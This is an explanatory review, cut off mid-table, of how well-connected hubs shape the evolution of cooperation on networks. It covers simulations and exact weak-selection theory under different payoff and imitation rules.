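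One proposed explanation is that hubs lead their communities. Simulations tested this in a single community whose hub never changed strategy, starting with 30 per cent cooperators. When the hub defected, no cooperators remained after 2,000 rounds, whatever the community's size. When it cooperated, everyone ended up cooperating in most runs, though less reliably in large communities. Defecting hubs earned more at the start, but after one round cooperating hubs earned more on average. In the full network, this gives defecting hubs a reason to copy cooperating ones.

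Community size had a small effect in the full network too. At T = 2, limiting each community to 30 players raised average cooperation from about 94 per cent to more than 96 per cent.

The two versions of the single-community test differ only in the hub's strategy, so comparing them isolates the causal effect of that strategy, which the rewiring experiment did not do. But the test makes the hub unusually powerful. To represent the hub's income from other communities, Cooper and colleagues assumed that every player who compares itself with the hub copies it, even if the hub earns less than the player within the community.

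## What happens when cooperators or defectors are placed on hubs on purpose?

The most direct way to test whether a hub's strategy matters is to assign it. The researcher chooses which nodes start as cooperators, runs the game, and then repeats it on the same network with a different choice. The wiring and the number of hubs are the same in both runs, so neither can explain a difference in the outcome.

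Hubs are rare, so filling every hub with a cooperator takes far fewer cooperators than filling every leaf. A fair comparison of the two placements has to account for this difference.

Some copying rules also give any strategy on a hub an advantage. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a rule under which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty position. If payoffs have no influence, a lone cooperator takes over the network with a probability proportional to its degree. Among 1,000 players with an average degree of 4, this probability is 1.5 per cent for a cooperator with 60 neighbours and 0.05 per cent for one with two. A lone defector on the same hub would have the same chance as the cooperator. Under such a rule, a cooperator's success from a hub is evidence in favour of cooperation only if a defector starting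 there would do worse.

### Cooperators starting from nodes of a chosen degree

Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2017), in *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, initially placed cooperators on every node of one chosen degree and defectors on all other nodes. The cooperators were free to switch later. Most networks had 1,000 players, and the researchers averaged 2,000 runs for each setting. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0 and T = 1.4, with P at or slightly above 0.

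Players updated one at a time. Under the main rule, a player copied the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff was higher than its own. Repeating the simulations with proportional imitation produced the same pattern.

The results depended on how unequal the degrees were. The lower a scale-free network's power-law exponent γ, the more hubs it has.

| Network | Final cooperation as the starting degree rises |
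|---|---|
| Scale-free, γ = 1.6 | Falls at first, then rises to a high level when the hubs start as cooperators |
| Scale-free, γ = 2.7 | Falls, rises to a peak, then drops towards zero at the highest degrees |
| Scale-free, γ = 5.6 | Low throughout, and falling |
| Random, average degree 3.5 | Low throughout, and falling |

At γ = 1.6, nodes with two neighbours are about 76 times as common as nodes with 30. Cooperators starting on the nodes with two neighbours still did much worse than those starting on hubs. This is strong evidence that a few cooperators on hubs can achieve more than many on poorly connected nodes, but such a low γ is unusual.

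Cooperation also tended to spread from well-connected players to less connected ones. Defectors who switched to cooperation copied a neighbour with more links than their own in about 98 per cent of cases under the main rule and 69 per cent under proportional imitation. Neighbours tend to have more links than the player on any uneven network, but that explains only part of the pattern. The average neighbour had 1.59 times as many links as the player, while the neighbours these defectors copied had about seven times as many as the defector under the main rule and 5.8 times as many under proportional imitation.

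Under a third rule, based on experiments with people, the starting positions of cooperators and defectors did not affect the final level of cooperation. Under this rule, a player's chance of cooperating depends on its own last move and on how many of its neighbours cooperated. Defectors sometimes begin to cooperate even when none of their neighbours do, so cooperation does not have to spread from the original cooperators.

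### When starting on hubs is not enough

A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing when S = 0, however many neighbours it has. Cooperating hubs therefore need cooperating neighbours from the start, and in this experiment those could only be other nodes of the same degree. Vilone and colleagues estimate how many such neighbours a node has on average if links are random apart from the degrees:

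k² × (share of nodes with degree k) / (average degree).

On a scale-free network, this is proportional to k^(2−γ). Quadrupling the starting degree multiplies it by about 1.7 at γ = 1.6, but by only 0.38 at γ = 2.7. In the network with γ = 2.7, the best-connected nodes are too rare to support one another, which explains why cooperation fell again at the highest degrees. A conference summary by Vilone and colleagues therefore recommends starting with "high-but-not-too-high degree nodes".

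That advice depends partly on using nodes of one exact degree. If cooperators instead filled every node above a chosen degree, each would also have better-connected cooperators among its neighbours. By the same reasoning, the number of cooperating neighbours would be proportional to k^(3−γ), which rises with degree at γ = 2.7. This holds only if the network is large enough to contain many nodes well above the chosen degree.

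Vilone and colleagues also ran simulations with a fixed number of initial cooperators on networks of 4,000 players. These runs always ended in full cooperation or full defection. Cooperators took over when they started on nodes of high enough degree and died out when the same number started on nodes of low degree. For high degrees, however, the researchers kept only networks that had enough such nodes, so the number of hubs was not quite constant.

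They explain that two cooperating hubs would probably fail, while five or six would probably form a group that could take over. A small example shows why, and how the result depends on temptation. Suppose P = 0 and the only cooperators are a few hubs that are all linked to each other:

- Two hubs earn 1 each, while any defector linked to one of them earns at least T. Since T is above 1, no defector copies them.
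- Three hubs earn 2 each. At T = 1.4, they out-earn a defector linked to one of them, but not one linked to two, who earns 2.8.
- Five hubs earn 4 each. They out-earn a defector linked to two of them, but not one linked to three, who earns 4.2.

At T = 1.3, the defector linked to three of the five hubs would earn only 3.9 and could not convert them. A group of n hubs can resist defectors linked to fewer than (n − 1)/T of its members, so a higher temptation requires a larger group or one with fewer shared neighbours. Vilone and colleagues did not test this, because they kept T at 1.4 and varied only P. Raising P changed the amount of cooperation but not the overall pattern. A higher P also gives defecting hubs a payoff from defecting neighbours, which they lack in the weak game. At P = 0.15, a defecting hub with 30 defecting neighbours earns 4.5, more than any of the five cooperators.

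### Deliberate and random placement

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) compares random and deliberate placement in a model where players choose rationally and can reciprocate, instead of copying better earners. When the first cooperators were placed at random, cooperation needed a higher return to invade a scale-free network than a network where all players had similar numbers of neighbours. A hub with only one or a few cooperating neighbours needed an especially high return to choose cooperation. When the first cooperators were placed on the hubs, the scale-free network needed the lower return, because the hubs were often linked and could support each other.

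Cooperators placed at random can also spread if the network has many potential starting points. *Density amplifiers of cooperation for spatial games* (Svoboda and Chatterjee, 2024) presents networks designed so that a small random share of cooperators almost always takes over. In these networks, hubs alternate with smaller nodes along a line, and most of each hub's neighbours are leaves. At T = 2, every hub has 40 neighbours and no other node has more than six.

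If a random 5 per cent of players cooperate, a given hub has about a 3 per cent chance of cooperating and having at least two cooperating neighbours. Such a hub can start converting its leaves, because the model rounds defectors' payoffs up and then lets cooperators win ties. Once the hub has 12 cooperating neighbours, no neighbour can earn more, since a defector with six neighbours earns at most 12. Svoboda and Chatterjee call such a hub "invincible". It converts the smaller node next to it, which then gains enough cooperating neighbours to convert the next hub.

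A network with 100 of these hubs has about 4,200 players and about a 95 per cent chance that at least one hub starts with the support it needs. Not every such hub becomes invincible, but Svoboda and Chatterjee prove that the probability of a complete takeover approaches 1 as the network grows.

The number of hubs matters when cooperators are placed at random, because each additional hub is another chance for the placement to succeed. It matters less when someone can choose the starting positions. A 5 per cent random start uses about 210 cooperators, while one hub and 12 of its leaves would be enough to begin the same takeover.

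In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games* (2025), Svoboda and Chatterjee study networks that favour cooperation in the donation game, which they call "promoters". The paper does not identify the best place on a network for a cooperator. Earlier researchers had found promoters for weak selection when the benefit was more than 1.5 times the cost. Svoboda and Chatterjee construct promoters for any benefit greater than the cost and any strength of selection. Each network works for a range of values, so the payoffs do not have to be set exactly.

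Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, notes that this result assumes accumulated payoffs and a rule under which a player dies before its neighbours compete to replace it. Under a different rule, where players reproduce first and their offspring replace neighbours, Chowdhury finds that the starting position can determine whether a network favours cooperation. On a line of five players with adjustable contact strengths, a randomly placed cooperator can have the advantage only if the benefit is more than seven times the cost. If new cooperators instead appear among newborn offspring, no choice of contact strengths gives them the advantage. Newborns appear most often at positions where players are frequently replaced, and rarely at the protected positions from which cooperation could spread.

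### Cooperators who never switch

The cooperators discussed so far could all become defectors. A committed cooperator keeps cooperating whatever it earns, but this does not guarantee that anyone will copy it.

If a committed cooperator occupies the hub of the five-leaf star and every leaf defects, each leaf earns more than the hub, so under proportional imitation no leaf ever copies it. An ordinary cooperator at the hub would soon switch to defecting. Commitment prevents that switch, but it does not spread cooperation.

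A cooperating hub with two cooperating leaves converts all the other leaves, even on a star with 50 leaves, and none of the three cooperators needs to be committed. But even 50 committed leaves cannot convert a defecting hub, because they get a payoff of zero and the hub copies only neighbours with higher payoffs than its own.

A committed hub is much more powerful if players sometimes copy neighbours who earn less. One common rule makes the probability that a leaf copies the hub

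1 / [1 + e^((leaf's payoff − hub's payoff)/K)],

where a larger K makes payoffs less important. At K = 1, a leaf earning 1.01 copies a hub earning nothing with probability 0.27. Once the leaf cooperates, its only neighbour is a committed cooperator, so it has no defector to copy. Every leaf must therefore eventually cooperate. At K = 0.1 the outcome is the same, but a leaf's first switch has a probability of only about 1 in 24,000 each time it compares itself with the hub.

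Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, calculated the effect of committed cooperators in a very large population where everyone meets everyone. Ordinary players copy others in proportion to their fitness, which is

1 − w + w × (average payoff per game).

The parameter w sets the strength of selection, from 0, where payoffs have no effect, to 1, where only payoffs count. If there are y committed cooperators for every ordinary player, Masuda found that all ordinary players eventually cooperate when

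T ≤ 1 + y/w.

Above this limit, some ordinary players continue to defect. Masuda's formulas give the following results:

| Committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players | Strength of selection, w | Highest T with full cooperation | Ordinary players who cooperate at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 10% |

The result does not depend on how many ordinary players cooperate at first, because the committed players always provide someone to copy. Their commitment does not have to be perfect, since Masuda found little difference when they ignored payoffs 90 per cent of the time instead of always.

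This mechanism also requires players to sometimes copy others who earn less than they do. In a well-mixed population, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so under proportional imitation no defector would copy a committed cooperator. Masuda's population has no network, so these figures do not show how many committed cooperators a hub could replace.

*Facilitators on networks reveal the optimal interplay between information exchange and reciprocity* (2014) varies the position of facilitators, another kind of fixed player, which raise the payoffs of neighbouring cooperators but not those of defectors. On Barabási–Albert networks, randomly placed facilitators began to mask the dilemma when they made up about half the population. Even more were needed when they were placed on nodes of low or intermediate degree. The study suggests that random placement has a greater effect because some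 facilitators land on hubs.

### Hubs that copy the majority

A hub can also ignore payoffs and copy the majority of its neighbours. In the weak game, this removes one of the main advantages of a cooperating hub, its ability to tolerate many defecting neighbours. On a star with 50 leaves, a hub that copies the majority needs 26 cooperating leaves to keep cooperating, instead of two. If it starts with 20, it soon defects and the remaining cooperators follow, even though the hub was earning 20 while each defecting leaf earned less than 2.

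This fits the earlier public goods simulations, where the advantage of hubs became fragile when players tended to conform. But copying the majority can help when the hub is the defector. Suppose the hub of the five-leaf star defects while all its leaves cooperate, and players update one at a time. A hub that copies the majority returns to cooperation if its turn comes before three leaves have defected, which happens about 59 per cent of the time. Any leaves that defected then copy the hub and cooperate again. If all players update at once, cooperation does not recover this way, because the leaves copy the hub's defection in the same round that the hub copies their cooperation.

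### Choosing where defectors start

Cooperators benefit from starting next to each other, but defectors usually do not. Two neighbouring defectors earn nothing from each other when P = 0, whereas each could have exploited a cooperator in the other's place. The best-connected nodes may therefore be poor starting positions for a group of defectors if those nodes are close together.

Yang, Benko and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations*, compared several ways of choosing where defectors start. They used the donation game, with a benefit three times the cost, on changing networks of 100 players. At each step, a newcomer copied an existing player's strategy and some of its links, and a randomly chosen player left. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The researchers let an all-cooperator network settle, introduced 1 to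 50 defectors, and measured how often cooperation collapsed over 10,000 runs.

They chose the defectors at random, by degree, or by betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest routes between others. They also tested a score that changes as defectors are chosen. It starts with the number of neighbours not yet chosen, then adds or subtracts points for each neighbour already chosen:

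score = unchosen neighbours ± Σ(1 + 0.1 × chosen neighbours of that neighbour),

where the sum covers the neighbours already chosen. Take a node with ten neighbours, three of them already chosen, each of which has two chosen neighbours. Adding gives it a score of 10.6 and subtracting gives 3.4. The plus sign therefore groups the defectors together, while the minus sign spreads them out.

When payoffs had only a small effect on who was copied, a few defectors did better in chosen positions than in random ones, especially if newcomers copied many links. With more defectors, the differences were smaller, but spreading them out worked best. When payoffs mattered more, grouping the defectors worked best. The networks then had a few very large hubs, and spreading the defectors out put some on poorly connected or isolated nodes. How much payoffs mattered also changed the shape of the network before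 the defectors arrived, so these results do not separate the effect of placement from that of stronger selection.

### Removing the hubs

In *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, Perc (2009) removed the hubs instead of changing their strategies. The simulations used Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 4. Players played the weak prisoner's dilemma and updated their strategies by proportional imitation. Perc repeatedly deleted the player with the most neighbours, along with all its links, and measured how much cooperation the remaining network supported. For comparison, Perc also deleted players at random.

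At T = 2, removing the 150 best-connected players, 3 per cent of the population, reduced the share of cooperators by 87 per cent. Removing up to 300 players at random had almost no effect. The loss was smaller at lower T if few hubs were removed. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector, removing hubs did almost no harm to cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low, but great harm when the cost was high.

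These results show that cooperation on such networks depends heavily on a few players, but they do not show that it depends on those players' strategies. Removing the best-connected 3 per cent of players also deletes about a third of all links, by a rough estimate from the usual degrees in a Barabási–Albert network, while removing 6 per cent of players at random deletes only about an eighth. Perc also calculated that the network breaks into separate pieces when about 2.8 per cent of the best-connected players are removed, close to the point where cooperation collapsed at high T.

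Removing a hub also differs from turning it into a defector. A missing hub cannot support cooperators, but it cannot exploit them or spread defection either. A direct test of strategy would keep the 150 hubs and all their links, and compare runs where the hubs start as cooperators with runs where they start as defectors.

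## Does the effect depend on hubs earning more than everyone else?

The effect depends largely on hubs earning more than everyone else. Most of the results so far assume that players compare their total earnings, which favours hubs because they play more games. If players compare average earnings per game, or if every game costs something to play, a cooperating hub can lose to a neighbour it would otherwise have converted.

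For example, a cooperating hub in a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.3 might have 20 neighbours, 15 of them cooperators. One of its defecting neighbours might be connected only to the hub and another cooperator.

| | Cooperating hub | Defecting neighbour | Who may copy whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated payoff | 15 × 1 = 15 | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 | the defector copies the hub |
| Averaged payoff | 15/20 = 0.75 | 2.6/2 = 1.3 | the hub copies the defector |

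With accumulated payoffs, a defector that picks the hub for comparison copies it with probability 12.4/26, or 0.48, whereas with averaged payoffs, a hub that picks this defector copies it with probability 0.55/1.3, or 0.42. More cooperating neighbours would not prevent this, because a cooperator cannot average more than 1.

On the five-leaf star, averaging payoffs removes the hub's protection completely. A defecting leaf plays only the hub, so it averages T as long as the hub cooperates, while the hub averages at most 0.8. At T = 1.01, a hub with one defecting leaf switches to defection after about 24 rounds on average, and its other leaves then switch too. With accumulated payoffs, the defecting leaf returned to cooperation within about two rounds. Under averaging, a single defector anywhere on the star ends cooperation, so the hub's initial strategy no longer decides the outcome.

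### Counting payoffs and counting games

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, averaging payoffs divides every total by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (Santos, 2012) shows that under a common copying rule, averaging then only weakens selection. Researchers working on grids could therefore use either method. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) compares the two methods on square lattices and scale-free Barabási–Albert networks. With accumulated payoffs, the scale-free networks supported cooperation clearly better than the lattices. Averaging made this support much weaker, and for some values of T and S the scale-free networks did worse than the lattices.

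Part of such a difference may come from weaker selection. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) notes that averaging can shrink payoff differences between individuals even if the selection parameter stays the same. Weaker selection cannot explain the example above, where averaging reverses the order of the two payoffs.

Maciejewski and colleagues point out that averaging payoffs makes hubs and leaves play different games. Suppose that in a donation game on a star with 20 leaves, a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 5. Averaging divides the hub's payoffs by 20, so a cooperating leaf still loses 1 but raises the hub's average by only 0.25. A cooperating hub gives each leaf 5 and lowers its own average by only 0.05 per leaf. The leaves, which make up most of the population, therefore lose more by cooperating than the hub gains. Under weak selection, a large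 star favours cooperation with accumulated payoffs if the partner gains more than three times what the cooperator loses, but never with averaged payoffs.

Even if a hub adds up all its payoffs, it may not have time to play every neighbour before it next reconsiders its strategy. To study this, Maciejewski and colleagues used a model in which one randomly chosen player acts at each step. With probability ω, it plays one game with a random neighbour. Otherwise, it compares its total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy, in which case its own total resets to zero. On average, each player starts ω/(1 − ω) games between comparisons, which is a third of a game at ω = 0.25 and nine games at ω = 0.9.

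Hubs still play more than others because many neighbours can choose them. If each player starts one game, a player takes part in roughly 1 + (its degree)/(average degree) games. With an average degree of 4, a hub with 60 neighbours plays about 16 games and a player with two neighbours plays about 1.5. The hub plays about 11 times as often as the other player, compared with 30 times as often if everyone played every neighbour.

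Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when players compared payoffs often, and did best with about three comparisons per game. When games were much more frequent than comparisons, the two networks became almost indistinguishable. On a lattice, a player who happens to play more games builds up a larger total payoff, becomes less likely to copy anyone, and so keeps adding to that total. The lattice develops a few high earners who, much like hubs, almost never change strategy. Their initial strategies have lasting effects even though they have no more neighbours than anyone else.

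### When every link costs something

Suppose that each game costs both players h, whatever they choose. A player with k neighbours then loses hk per round. With accumulated payoffs, the hub's lead over a neighbour becomes

(hub's payoff − neighbour's payoff) − h × (hub's degree − neighbour's degree).

With averaged payoffs, each player loses exactly h, so the difference between two players' payoffs doesn't change. The same is true with accumulated payoffs if both players have the same degree.

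In the opening example, the hub earns 12.4 more than the defector and has 18 more neighbours, so its lead disappears at h = 12.4/18, or about 0.69. At h = 0.7, the hub earns 1 and the defector 1.2. A hub with fewer cooperating neighbours loses its lead at a lower h. If only ten of the hub's 20 neighbours cooperate, and the hub is the defector's only cooperating neighbour, the lead disappears at h = 8.7/18, or about 0.48.

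Setting P = 0 is therefore a substantive assumption on a heterogeneous network, because adding a constant to every payoff changes which players look successful. In a well-mixed population, adding a constant has no effect under this kind of copying.

In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) simulated participation costs among 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours. On random networks where everyone had eight neighbours, the cost had no effect on cooperation. On Barabási–Albert networks, it produced three regimes.

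| Cost per game, h | What happened on Barabási–Albert networks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Earnings rose with degree, hubs seldom switched, and cooperation was more common than on the regular networks |
| 0.24 to about 2 | Earnings fell with degree and hubs switched more often than other players |
| Above about 2 | Low-degree players kept their initial strategies for a very long time and tended to pass them on to hubs |

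In the middle range, the advantage over regular networks shrank quickly as h rose. It lasted up to T = 1.4 at h = 0.3 but only up to T = 1.1 at h = 0.6, and it was gone at h = 1. At that cost, a cooperator earns nothing from another cooperator and loses 1 to every defector, so extra neighbours cannot raise its total.

At the highest costs, about half the players still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the value of T. Half had cooperated at the start and strategies were changing extremely slowly, so this was not a recovery. Masuda expects cooperation to decline over a much longer run.

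A negative h is a bonus for taking part. Masuda places it in the same regime as free participation, where heterogeneous networks do well. But a bonus can also protect a defecting hub, because income that comes from links alone strengthens whichever strategy the hub already has. In an earlier example, a defecting hub with 100 neighbours had already converted its leaves and earned 1.01, while a cooperating hub with six neighbours earned 5, so the larger hub eventually copied the smaller one. With a bonus of 0.1 per game, the larger hub earns 11.01 and the smaller one 5.6, so only the cooperating hub can switch.

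### Between totals and averages

Players might give some weight to totals and some to averages. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, used the formula

α × (accumulated payoff) + (1 − α) × (averaged payoff),

where α = 1 means that only totals count and α = 0 that only averages do. In the opening example, the hub scores 0.75 + 14.25α and the defector 1.3 + 1.3α. The hub is ahead once α exceeds about 0.04, so even a small weight on totals is enough to reverse the result.

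The simulations used Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players with an average degree of 4. At α = 1, cooperators dominated at every T up to 2. Cooperation declined continuously as α fell, and at α = 0 it was nearly extinct for T above 1.2, much as on regular networks.

At T = 1.5, hubs were the last players to begin defecting as α fell, while players with few neighbours began at much higher values of α. Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators could still take over the hubs when α was close to 0, but kept losing them to defectors. A hub that often changes strategy cannot give its neighbours steady support. At α = 1, players of middle and high degree hardly ever changed strategy.

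A count of cooperating hubs can therefore be misleading. Two networks may have the same share of cooperating hubs at a given moment, but a network whose hubs keep switching strategies may have far less cooperation.

Strategies generally spread from players with more neighbours to those with fewer. This direction reversed only when α was almost exactly 0. So hubs do not need the full advantage of accumulated payoffs to spread their strategies to their neighbours, but they need more of it to maintain a high level of cooperation.

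### Which rule fits which situation?

Accumulating payoffs makes sense when each relationship brings in additional income. A shop with more customers usually earns more, and dividing its income by the number of customers would hide that. Marta Santos similarly argues that averaging treats everyone as equivalent, whereas heterogeneous networks are meant to represent people who interact more than others do. Maciejewski and colleagues also consider accumulation more natural for comparing networks, since everyone then plays the same game, but they object to assuming that a hub has time for every neighbour.

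Average payoffs make more sense when people judge a strategy by its return per deal or per hour. Participation costs matter most when people cannot avoid taking part. Masuda's examples are environmental problems, political conflicts and human relationships, where the best available result may be only the least harmful one.

The cost of helping can grow with the number of people helped or stay fixed. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) distinguish three common cases. A blood donor who tries to meet every recipient's full need bears a higher cost for each additional recipient. A donor who gives a fixed amount bears the same cost however many people share it. A developer of open-source software also has a fixed cost, but every user gets the full benefit. A hub's position is very different in each case, even on the same network.

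### Dividing a contribution among groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and the group then splits it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. On a network, each player usually belongs to one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. A hub with 20 neighbours therefore plays in 21 groups.

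A cooperator can make a full contribution to every group (a fixed cost per game) or divide one contribution among all its groups (a fixed cost per individual). On the five-leaf star, dividing reduces the hub's total cost from 6 to 1, but a cooperating leaf's only from 2 to 1. The table shows how large r must be for a cooperating hub to earn more than a defecting leaf when players add up their payoffs.

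| Cooperating leaves | Full contribution to each group | One contribution divided among groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 3 | above 3 |
| 1 | above 2.4 | above 1.7 |
| 2 | above 2 | above 1.2 |
| 3 | above 1.7 | any r above 1 |
| 4 | above 1.5 | any r above 1 |

At r = 1.6, for example, the hub needs four cooperating leaves if it contributes the full amount to each group, but only two if it divides its contribution among them. Contributing is a dilemma in every group at this value, because even in a group of two a player gets back only 0.8 of each unit it contributes. Dividing the contribution has the opposite effect to Masuda's participation cost, because the hub's total contribution no longer grows with its number of links.

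Marta Santos found that dividing contributions sharply raised cooperation in group games, as it had in Pacheco and colleagues' two-player game. Two reviews, *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) and *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), also report that scale-free networks promote cooperation more under this rule. The 2013 review explains that a defector's advantage over a cooperator in each group equals the amount the cooperator contributes there. If cooperators split a total contribution of 1 equally among their groups, that advantage is 1/3 over a cooperator with two neighbours but only 1/21 over a hub with 20.

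Group games can also favour cooperation when hubs have no earnings advantage. In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) average payoffs over groups and find that a large star network favours cooperation under weak selection if the multiplication factor r is above 4. When neighbours compete to replace a player who dies, a dead leaf always takes the hub's strategy because the hub is its only neighbour, and only leaves compete to replace a dead hub, so the hub's payoff never affects which strategy spreads.

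This test of cooperation is less demanding than it may seem. A cooperating leaf contributes one unit to its own group and one to the hub's, and gets r/2 back from its own group alone. When r is above 4, that return exceeds the two units it contributed, so the leaf no longer faces a dilemma. With accumulated payoffs, Wang and Su find that joining large stars at their hubs lowers the required r to any value above 1 under the same replacement rule.

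### A threshold for hubs in larger groups

Some groups do not consist of one player and all its neighbours. A hypergraph represents each group directly, as a set of any number of players. Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, use one to calculate when a cooperating hub earns more than its average defecting neighbour. If every group has s members and cooperators pay in full, r must exceed

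s / [1 + (s − 1)(q_hub − ξ × q_def)].

Here q_hub is the share of cooperators among the hub's fellow group members, and q_def is the same share for its defecting neighbours. ξ is the number of groups an average neighbour belongs to, divided by the number the hub belongs to.

In a very large well-mixed population, cooperation needs r above the group size s. Suppose that both shares of cooperators are one half and the hub belongs to ten times as many groups as its neighbours, so ξ = 0.1. The hub then needs r above 1.38 in groups of two, 1.58 in groups of three and 1.79 in groups of five. This threshold rises with group size, but falls from 69 to 36 per cent of the well-mixed value. Averaging each player's payoff over its groups is equivalent to setting ξ to 1 in the formula. With equal shares of cooperators, the hub's threshold then returns to s, so the hub no longer has an advantage.

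The formula covers only the first comparison between a hub and its neighbours, but simulations showed a similar pattern. Burgio and colleagues turned triangles of linked players into three-player groups on scale-free networks of 500 players. With all the triangles converted, cooperation began to survive at an r of 60 per cent of the well-mixed value, down from 78 per cent with none converted. On random networks without large hubs, this threshold stayed just below the well-mixed value.

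### Who gains when cooperation spreads from hubs?

The earnings that make a hub worth copying may come from its followers' losses. Suppose each cooperator on a star with 20 leaves gives up 1 to produce a benefit of 2, which it divides equally among its neighbours. If everyone cooperates, the hub receives 40 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 39. Each leaf receives 0.1 and gives up 1, so it loses 0.9. The population gains 21 in total, but every leaf would be better off if nobody cooperated.

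McAvoy and colleagues found the same problem on a coauthorship network of 379 scientists. Selection began to favour cooperation when the benefit was about 2.6 times the cost, but at that point 75 of them would have done better if nobody had cooperated. Everyone gained only when the benefit was at least 34 times the cost. When costs and benefits both grew with the number of neighbours, as in the donation game, cooperation never evolved at the expense of the poorest players.

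One remedy is for cooperators to put part of the benefit into a pool that everyone shares equally. On a star of 100 players with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the leaves make a net gain if slightly more than half goes into the pool. But pooling half the benefit doubles the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation to spread.

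## What does exact theory say when payoffs matter only slightly?

Most of the results so far assume that players copy only neighbours who earn more than they do. Exact theory usually assumes that payoffs barely affect copying, so players imitate poorer neighbours almost as often as richer ones. Under this assumption, called weak selection, and the theory's most common copying rule, a single star never favours cooperation. Two joined stars do if the benefit of cooperating is large enough compared with its cost.

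### Why weak selection makes the problem solvable

The theory uses the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and a copying rule called death-birth updating:

1. Everyone plays all their neighbours and averages the payoffs.
2. A random player gives up its strategy.
3. It takes the strategy of one of its neighbours. Each neighbour's chance of being the source is proportional to 1 + δ × (that neighbour's average payoff).

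The parameter δ is the strength of selection. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the player has two neighbours, a defector and a cooperator, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 1.5 respectively. The player copies the defector with a probability of 50.2 per cent and the cooperator with a probability of 49.8 per cent.

At δ = 0, payoffs have no influence and strategies spread by chance alone. This process, called neutral drift, has an exact solution, and *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) explains that weak selection can be treated as a small correction to it. No such shortcut exists for strong selection. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) note that no efficient method can solve the general problem unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems that appear hard can be solved efficiently.

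A network of N players "favours" cooperation if a randomly placed lone cooperator takes over with probability above the 1/N benchmark and a lone defector does so with probability below it. In the donation game under weak selection, a network favours cooperation when b/c exceeds a critical ratio that depends only on the network and the copying rule, although on some networks no value of b/c is high enough.

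The critical ratio is the point where the probability of takeover crosses 1/N, but it doesn't show how steeply that probability rises beyond it. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) therefore warns against ranking networks by this ratio alone.

Allen and colleagues checked their results in simulations of 100 players with δ = 0.025 and c = 1, where cooperating reduces a player's chance of being copied by about 2.5 per cent. They chose that figure because experiments had found that a cooperative behaviour in yeast reduces fitness by the same amount. The predicted critical ratios remained accurate in these simulations.

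### The critical ratio for any network

On a large regular network, where everyone has k neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

Ohtsuki and colleagues published this rule in 2006. It follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete to pass their strategy to the same neighbour. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, so its average benefit is higher by b/k. But cooperating lowers its average payoff by c. With four neighbours each, b must therefore be more than four times c.

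Allen and colleagues extended the theory to networks where degrees differ. Their method traces a player's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on. This path through the network is like a random walk. If the walks from two players soon meet, the players probably copied the same source and have the same strategy.

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times for two such walks to meet if they start one, two or three random steps apart. The critical ratio is

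(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

When a player gives up its strategy, its neighbours compete to replace it with their own, so a cooperator's rivals are two steps away. The larger t₂ is, the less often those rivals cooperate and the greater the cooperator's disadvantage in costs. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away and its rivals' neighbours are three steps away, so it has more cooperating neighbours than its rivals do if t₃ is larger than t₁. Otherwise, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

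For four players in a line, t₁ = 2.52, t₂ = 1.52 and t₃ = 2.90, so the critical ratio is 1.52/0.38 = 4.

Larger networks require a computer, because every pair of players adds an equation. Allen and colleagues solved nearly 14 million equations for a network of 5,253 people from the Framingham Heart Study. These people had 6.5 contacts on average, and the network's critical ratio was 7.96. A Facebook network with an average of 43.7 contacts per person had a critical ratio of 48.5. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) presents a faster method and applies it to eight more Facebook networks.

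Allen and colleagues also examined 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. About 71 per cent could favour cooperation, and all of these had a critical ratio above their average degree. Cooperation generally became harder as the average degree rose, but networks with identical degree sequences could have different critical ratios.

### Why joining two stars helps

On a star, as in the group games under this rule, only the leaves' payoffs matter. All leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, but cooperating leaves also lose c, so defecting leaves always have higher payoffs and are more likely to pass their strategy to the hub. In the formula, t₁ and t₃ are equal, so the critical ratio is infinite.

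Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, calculated what happens when such stars are joined. With two equal stars and many leaves, the results are:

| How the stars are joined | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| Not joined | none is high enough |
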